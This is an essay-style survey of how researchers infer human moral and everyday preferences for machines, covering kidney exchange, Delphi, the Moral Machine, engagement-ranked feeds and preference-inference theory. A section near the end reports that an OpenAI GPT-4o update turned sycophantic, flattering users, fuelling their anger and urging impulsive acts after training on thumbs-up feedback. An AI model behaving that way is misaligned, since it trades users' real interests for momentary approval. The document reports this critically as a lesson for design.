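Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave public opinion a smaller role. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor who is not compatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Sometimes there is a tie. For example, two patients with blood type B might each bring a donor with type A, when only one pair has a type A patient and a type B donor. Only one of the type B patients can swap, and the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

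Freedman and colleagues used people's judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 people which attributes a policy morally ought to take into account and which it ought not to. Age had the most mentions in favour (80, with 10 against), although the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions in favour, and general health had 44. No other attribute had more than 18.

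They then asked 289 other people to choose between fictional patients who differed only in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and whether they had skin cancer in remission. From these choices they estimated a score for each of the eight possible patients, using the formula

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is the choice model of the earlier sections, with each score equal to e raised to the patient's value. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer scored 1, and the same patient with cancer scored 0.236. The model predicts that 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81 per cent, of people would choose the patient without cancer.

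In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm found a match for about 62 per cent of patients of every type. With the scores as tie-breakers, the overall rate stayed the same, but patients with the highest score got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. The change mostly affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, and this barely changed who got a match. A model that predicted the survey answers more accurately but ranked the eight patients in the same order would therefore have been no more useful. The researchers don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they think would need input from patients, donors and surgeons.

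Noothigattu and colleagues criticise using these scores to measure benefit. If 90 per cent of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that society gains nine times as much from treating the young one. Freedman and colleagues avoid the worst consequences of this problem by never using the scores to decide between one transplant and two.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, tried to cover everyday life in general. They trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. A user types in a situation and Delphi gives a verdict. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

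Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgement on 92.8 per cent of held-out situations, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a figure of 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, so the 92.8 per cent score measures agreement with them. The public put more than four million queries to Delphi, and many of the answers were poor. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi classed spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to make racist and sexist statements, and its developers added a disclaimer within days.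 The high score on held-out data probably did not predict these failures because visitors asked questions unlike those in the training data.

The 2021 version presents Delphi as a step towards teaching machines "moral sense", whereas the 2025 version describes it as predicting "the moral judgements of US participants". The later description is more accurate. Anyone who uses such predictions to design a machine has to assume that people's answers show what they want a machine to do, that they would stand by those answers, and that what they want is right.

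### What a forced choice leaves out

Moral Machine players have to choose who dies. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what people choose when they can also treat everyone equally. They surveyed roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain, randomly assigning each person to one of two versions. In the first, people had to say, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women. The second added the option of treating the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent chose it.

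If people in the first group had been indifferent between men and women, they would have split about evenly, so most of them evidently leaned towards saving women. But leaning one way when forced to choose is different from wanting a car to favour that side. A choice model fitted to the forced answers would give women a large advantage of ln(0.877 / 0.123) ≈ 1.96. Those answers do not show that nearly everyone would rather the car ignored sex.

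In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study. The first two options used the word "kill", but the third, equal treatment, did not. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could just as accurately be described as one that kills them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the third option was to decide "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that this lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Most people still chose equal treatment for sex, fitness and social status.

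Awad and colleagues also had their own unpublished data from 585,531 players. After the thirteen dilemmas, players could adjust a slider for each of the game's nine factors, with the middle meaning equal treatment.

| Feature | Choices in the Moral Machine | Most common slider answer | Bigman and Gray, with equal treatment as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | strongly favour the young | favours the young | about 80% for equal treatment (first wording) |
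| Sex | weakly favour women | equal treatment | 92.6% for equal treatment (second wording) |
| Fitness | weakly favour the fit | equal treatment | 88.8% for equal treatment (second wording) |
| Social status | favour high status | equal treatment | 84.7% for equal treatment (second wording) |
| Crossing legally | strongly favour the law-abiding | favours the law-abiding | 53.1% for sparing the law-abiding (second wording) |

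Awad and colleagues see social status as the one clear case where players' choices differed from what they said they wanted. They accept that these choices may reflect a bias that the players would not want cars to act on.

Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's own choices. This may have pulled the slider answers towards those choices, although more than 99 per cent of these players moved at least one slider. The methods agree on sex, fitness and status, where people seem to want equal treatment. They disagree on age, so it isn't clear from these data what the public wants a car to do when it must hit either a child or an old man.

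### Answers that change

Researchers usually ask each person a moral question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people some of the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, and in each case participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Six of the cases appeared in every session, with the layout changed so that participants would be less likely to notice.

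When nearly everyone agreed on the answer, people almost never changed their minds. In the larger study (52 participants after exclusions), people gave their own more common answer to the three controversial cases only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. This inconsistency limits how accurately even a model fitted to one person can predict their answers in such cases.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible cases. Some disagreement is inevitable because the models learn from different cases, so they repeated the exercise with an invented participant who always followed the same rules. Those models agreed 88.6 per cent of the time. Models of two different people agreed 73.4 per cent of the time, so people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another.

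People changed their answers most when the model of their judgements gave the two patients similar scores, and they took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. This could mean that they had no firm preference in close cases and picked either patient. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would care which of them was chosen. Close cases are also the most informative for a researcher studying where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

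If people waver at random, averaging over a million players removes most of the effect, as Noothigattu and colleagues argue for careless answers. Averaging doesn't help when a system is supposed to represent the views of one doctor or a small committee.

### The same answer for different reasons

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. One of the cases they used was among the controversial ones in the stability study:

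| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life expected from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

Fourteen of the 20 chose patient A. Three of them, whom the researchers call P4, P15 and P18, got there in different ways.

P4 ignored waiting time and working hours, and found that everything else favoured A. P15 counted three points for A and two for B, and gave extra weight to dependants and years of life. P18 treated having dependants as yes or no, which made the patients equal on that factor. P18 also thought the two-year difference in waiting time was small, and so based the decision on years of life.

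A model that predicted "patient A" for all three would be right every time. If B had been waiting for 15 years, though, P4 would presumably still choose A, having refused to look at waiting time at all. P18 had set waiting time aside only because the difference was small, and might well switch to B. As with the reframed coin flip, we can distinguish P4 from P18 only by asking the second question.

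People also had different reasons for caring about the same feature. Some counted waiting time because they took it as a sign of urgent need, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought those who had waited longest should go first. If doctors found a better way to measure urgency, the first group would no longer need to consider waiting time, but the third would still want to count it. A model trained on the old choices would keep giving waiting time the same weight for everyone.

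Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usual models don't suit such reasoning. A sum of weighted features can't easily represent someone who ignores waiting time until it passes five years, and half the participants used thresholds or similar transformations. Models made of explicit rules could represent this, but might need an unmanageable number of rules. Neural networks might predict people's answers, but that would not show that they reached them the way people do.

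The study has obvious limits. The 20 participants were members of the public, not doctors or policymakers. Their stated reasons may not have been their real ones, as the experiments with secretly switched choices suggest, and some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four changed their minds about what mattered while explaining themselves. That is a problem for measuring fixed preferences, but it may mean the interview produced better-considered answers than a survey would have.

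### Removing a preference from a model

Freedman and colleagues argue that a moral machine should give us the reason an act is wrong as well as the verdict, because otherwise we can't justify its decisions or check whether it is working properly. A small example shows what this can add. Suppose a choice model of the Moral Machine gives a homeless man a value of 0.2 and an executive 0.9. The model predicts that players will save the homeless man

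e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^0.9) ≈ 33%

of the time. Suppose also that the researcher built the values from separate terms, with 0.6 for being a man, −0.4 for being homeless and +0.3 for being an executive. A designer who thinks that status should not count can delete the last two terms, and each man then has a 50 per cent chance. A neural network trained on the same choices would also predict 33 per cent, but it has no status term to delete.

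A larger choice model, such as Agrawal and colleagues' final one, may have several terms that reflect status, and a designer would have to find them all.

Designers can also withhold information from a neural network. If they retrain it on data that list homeless men and male executives simply as men, it has to treat the two alike. This would work well for the Moral Machine, where the inputs are a short list of character types and no other input reveals a man's status.

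Leaving out an input works less well when another input carries the same information. Suppose that half the men in the training data are homeless and half are executives, and that 80 per cent of the homeless men carry several large bags but only 20 per cent of the executives do. The players care only about status. A network that receives the bags but not the status will predict that players save a man with bags over a man without them only about 40 per cent of the time, so a car that used it would still tend to disadvantage homeless men. Freedman and colleagues left race out of the patient descriptions in their own system, but acknowledge that subtler forms of bias could remain.

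A choice model refitted without the status terms would have the same fault, because its weight on carrying bags would absorb part of the preference. But anyone could see that negative weight and question it. The designer could then fit the model with both features, so that status accounted for the preference and the weight on bags fell to about zero, and delete only the status terms. The designer could also train a network on both features and then set the status input to the same value for everyone, but it would be harder to check that the network had not spread the preference over other inputs.

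Labelling a model's terms makes the model easier to examine, but the labels can also mislead. A term called "waiting time" could stand for urgency, suffering or fairness, and a designer who deleted it to remove one of these would also remove the other two.

### From what people think to what a machine should do

Even a model that got everyone's reasons right would only describe what people think. The argument for building machines on it anyway is that no better authority is available and that combining many opinions cancels out individual mistakes. But it doesn't cancel mistakes that most people share. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might well show a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. An accurate model of the real game would reproduce players' tendency to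 protect criminals less than other people when the alternative is saving a dog, but it would not settle whether a car should do the same.

The Moral Machine researchers made fairly modest claims for the data. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) proposed that people's preferences could contribute to "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers would benefit from knowing citizens' preferences, partly because decisions that offend the public could derail the industry. A government can consider public opinion in this way without treating it as correct. However, Awad, Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, who helped write the reply, also worked on the voting system, and the paper on that system proposes using the data "to automate decisions".

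Jiang and colleagues based Delphi on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. He later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", sometimes revising a principle that conflicts with people's judgements and sometimes rejecting a widespread judgement that conflicts with justice. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a basis for the first half of this process, and accept that a model trained only on crowdworkers' judgements will copy the workers' shared prejudices.

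Research on language models mostly still treats people's verdicts as the standard. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with reference answers, often from crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and only 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree, and that researchers should assess the quality of a model's reasoning instead. This would be an improvement, though Wang's warning about plausible rationales also applies.

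In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving derived from ethical principles. In unavoidable accidents, the rules forbid any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. They allow general programming that reduces the number of people hurt, and they put human life before animals. Moral Machine players would agree with putting people before animals, and Bigman and Gray's participants would agree with most of the other rules. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk, to one that also considers who those people are.

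The clearest conflict between the rules and players' choices is over age, since most players saved a boy rather than a man. That preference alone doesn't show that the commission was wrong. Someone who wants to change the rule needs a reason, such as that children have more years left to live. But that would also be a reason to save a healthy adult rather than one of the same age with a fatal illness. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to limit the reason or give it up.

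## When what people do is not what they want

Unlike players of the Moral Machine, people scrolling through a social media feed usually aren't knowingly answering a question, but the companies that run the feeds treat their behaviour as if it were an answer. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). Ranking posts this way assumes that people want to see more of whatever they engage with.

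### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the shelves. The owner can't stop eating Doritos once a bag is open, and so has always bought just a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones. It correctly predicts that the owner will eat them, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

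They call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know something about a person's mind, such as a preference, but has data only on actions and must work backwards from them. Submarine sonar involves a similar problem, because it records only how long sound takes to return. Turning that time into a distance requires physics, including how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. For behaviour, the equivalent of the physics is an account of how wants turn into actions. Without one, more data doesn't help, because a model could reach the noise ceiling for predicting what the owner eats and still not reveal what the owner wants to eat.

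The same problem arises when a program learns from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained to predict their diagnoses will learn these errors along with their expertise, and reproducing the errors will raise its score on held-out diagnoses.

The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from Agan and colleagues' audit of Facebook, described in *The Inversion Problem*. In the United States, Facebook's main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it ranked posts by friends of another religion lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not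 show this bias. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but together these findings suggest that quick, automatic clicks show biases that people would not endorse if they thought about them.

### A user with two sides

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a company that optimises a feed for a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. The company is trying to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

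The user sees one item after another. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

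A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, the user keeps scrolling on impulse for another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side knows roughly how sessions go, and doesn't open the app if the average benefit is negative.

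Let W be 1, v be 1.5 and q be 0.9, so the reflective side wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the company changes the content.

| Content | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No impulsive scrolling (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| The reflective side stays interested for longer (p = 0, q = 13/14) | 14 | 7 |
| Somewhat "moreish" (p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
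| Even more moreish (p = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |

A company that records only session length can't tell the two feeds with 14 items apart, although one benefits the user seven times as much as the other. If the available posts differ mainly in how moreish they are, better predictions of what keeps people scrolling will lead the company to choose the more moreish ones, and the user's benefit will fall. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the longest sessions leave the user with no benefit. In this example, that happens at 15 items. If the posts become any more moreish, the user quits, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero.

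A feed need not avoid moreish content altogether, because people may also value it on reflection. Suppose that v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. The user's benefit is then highest, at about 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and a session lasts 12 items. Sessions are longest, at about 24 items, when p is about 0.93, but the user then gets no benefit.

Maximising engagement works well if little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, unlike a bowl of crisps. Engagement can mislead even without impulsive scrolling, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

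The model is theoretical and wasn't fitted to data. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones, which is debatable. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and later says they should have read a book may just be giving the more respectable answer.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. They needed this comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

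Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. They said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
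|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so an increase in time spent is a poor guide to whether people want the political content that the ranking selects.

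The researchers also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and there were fewer tweets by people on that side. A modified version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of these problems. So asking people what they want doesn't remove every bias. The Facebook audit found that ranking by stated preferences made feeds less biased, but it looked at race and religion, and people may be more willing to defend a preference for their own political side.

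The study looked at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. It doesn't show that the feed changes people's politics in the long run. A separate experiment with the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on polarisation over periods of up to three months.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap after Twitter had become X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024, labelled each post with the values it expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values the participants said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts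 had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted their values much less well, perhaps because they were arguing. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had only 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, and replies were rare.

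### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no algorithm can infer what people want from their behaviour without further assumptions, even if it observes everything they do, including their mistakes.

One model describes a person using two components. The reward function represents how much the person values each outcome. The planner turns those values into actions and includes all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both components.

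Consider someone who always chooses salad over crisps:

| | Value of salad | Value of crisps | How they choose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | +1 | −1 | take the option with the highest value | salad |
| Perfectly perverse planner | −1 | +1 | take the option with the lowest value | salad |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | take salad, whatever its value | salad |

All three descriptions fit every observation. A new question could separate loss aversion from curved utility in the case of the refused coin flip, but new questions won't separate these descriptions. If the observer adds cake, the perfect planner values it at 0.5 and the perverse planner at −0.5, and both still choose salad. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing leaves behaviour the same in any situation. A helper that wrongly settled on the perverse planner would fill the kitchen with crisps.

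Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Preferring the simpler description doesn't help here because the perverse description is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so the two programs have almost the same length. Some useless descriptions are even simpler, such as one in which the person wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless descriptions are among the simplest. They also conjecture that a realistic description is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears, but they support this only with informal arguments.

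Surely nobody is perfectly perverse, but we don't learn this from behaviour alone, because the perverse description fits all behaviour. We assume it, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". The choice models in the earlier sections also make a normative assumption, that people are more likely to choose what they value more.

Less extreme versions of the problem are common. Someone who eats crisps on four evenings out of five might like them and sometimes forget them, or might be trying to give them up and mostly failing. A kind host would refill the bowl only in the first case.

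Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. We could find out by watching her play when she knows his cards, but only if we assume she is then able to get what she wants. Looking at how she makes the decision would help if we could tell which parts of her reasoning were estimates of Bob's hand and which were wishes.

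### Adding assumptions

Researchers have responded by looking for assumptions they can defend with evidence, some of which come from psychology. For example, people tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Eye-tracking studies measured this habit, and search engines can now correct for it when they learn from clicks. *The Inversion Problem* uses this example to show that designers don't need a complete theory of the mind, because correcting for one known bias already improves the ranking.

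Another approach is to study people when their goal is known. A professional tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a researcher who assumes this can infer from the player's choices of serve how likely the player thinks each serve is to succeed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes similar work that used tasks with known goals to estimate how people's actions depart from the best ones. A researcher could then apply that estimate where the goal is unknown. However, a tennis professional's errors on court may tell us little about the errors the same person makes when using a phone late at night.

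How much an observer can infer about someone's preferences depends on how much they assume about that person's choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what works. If the observer assumes only that the learner's choices become nearly as good as the best available, they can work out the learner's favourite action in each situation but not how the learner ranks the rest. If the observer assumes that the learner chooses better options more often according to a precise formula, they can infer much more, but real people don't fit that assumption exactly.

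Changing the situation can also rule out some explanations. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a user with confirmation bias, who learns more from welcome results than from unwelcome ones, can behave exactly like an unbiased user whose rewards are on a different scale. Observation alone can't tell the two apart, so the paper argues for active intervention. Such experiments can't rule out the perfectly perverse planner, but they can distinguish between explanations that a psychologist would take seriously.

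The remaining option is to ask people. Even then, the answer depends on what they are asked and when.

### The GPT-4o update

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It had finished releasing the update three days earlier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

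OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

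This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much of the change came from the ratings. The case still shows that explicit feedback can mislead. Pressing a thumbs-up button is more deliberate than lingering on a post, but it records how a response feels at the time. Someone told that their risky plan is brilliant may be pleased with the answer and regret it a month later. In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

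Many users were attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI announced its successor, GPT-5, in August 2025 and planned to retire the older model. Within days the company agreed to keep it for paying customers, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI later set the final shutdown for 13 February 2026. By then, it said, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day, but more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, according to The Decoder. Signing a petition is a more considered act than clicking on impulse, but it doesn't settle whether the model was good for these users, because people can also sincerely defend something they have come to depend on.

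### What a designer can do

The most direct remedy is to ask people as well as observe them. *You Know What You Will Like*, a November 2026 study of the film recommendation site MovieLens, found that members' own guesses at how they would rate a film predicted their later ratings better than all of the site's machine signals combined. Adding the guesses to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter, but the guesses alone were almost as accurate as the two together. Members may have felt some pull to stick to the guesses they had written down, which could explain part of the advantage.

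Asking people what they want takes their attention, and they often don't answer. Most of the MovieLens prompts went unanswered. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with a news recommendation platform's weekly surveys, even after the platform shortened them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that questionnaires reflect satisfaction with videos more accurately than behaviour does but produce much less data.

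A company doesn't need an answer from everyone, though. It can survey a small sample, learn how answers relate to behaviour and apply the result to similar users and posts. In the pantry example, a survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that teenage athletes mostly don't. Many platforms already do this. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers can make users more likely to return. Most platforms still give engagement much more weight than survey answers.

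Designers can also change the system for a random group of people and compare what happens. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) did this with job recommendations. In 2022, the researchers emailed recommendations to 102,314 job seekers to test whether people respond better to lists that combine the jobs they would like with the jobs they could get. They used the results to design new algorithms, which they tested on another 150,000 people in 2023. Such trials need many participants and, in this case, more than a year between rounds. They also expose people to versions that may turn out to be worse.

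How useful a trial is depends on the outcome it measures. OpenAI's A/B test was an intervention too, and it favoured the sycophantic model because it measured whether users liked the model at the time. Trials that measured well-being have been more informative. In randomised experiments that got people to stop using social media, participants did not become less happy, and some became happier, which no one could have predicted from records of their clicks.

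The third remedy is to measure later regret. In the model of the two-sided user, a company could ask people how many items they had wanted to see and compare the answer with how many they saw. If they wanted 10 and saw 14, the excess of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8 and the feed is very moreish. If they wanted 14 and saw 14, p is 0. This comparison distinguishes the two feeds that looked identical from session length alone. A company could also ask people how satisfied they were after short and long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is both valuable and moreish, and the company might help people to stop.

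The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical so far. The remedy is also slow, because people need time to regret something, and it can miss those who regretted it most, since they may have left and can't be surveyed. A company also shouldn't try to reduce regret to zero. It could do that by driving everyone away. In the example where moreish posts were also more valuable, the user was best off while still scrolling about two items too far, with a benefit of 9.7. A feed with no regret would have given them a benefit of 5.
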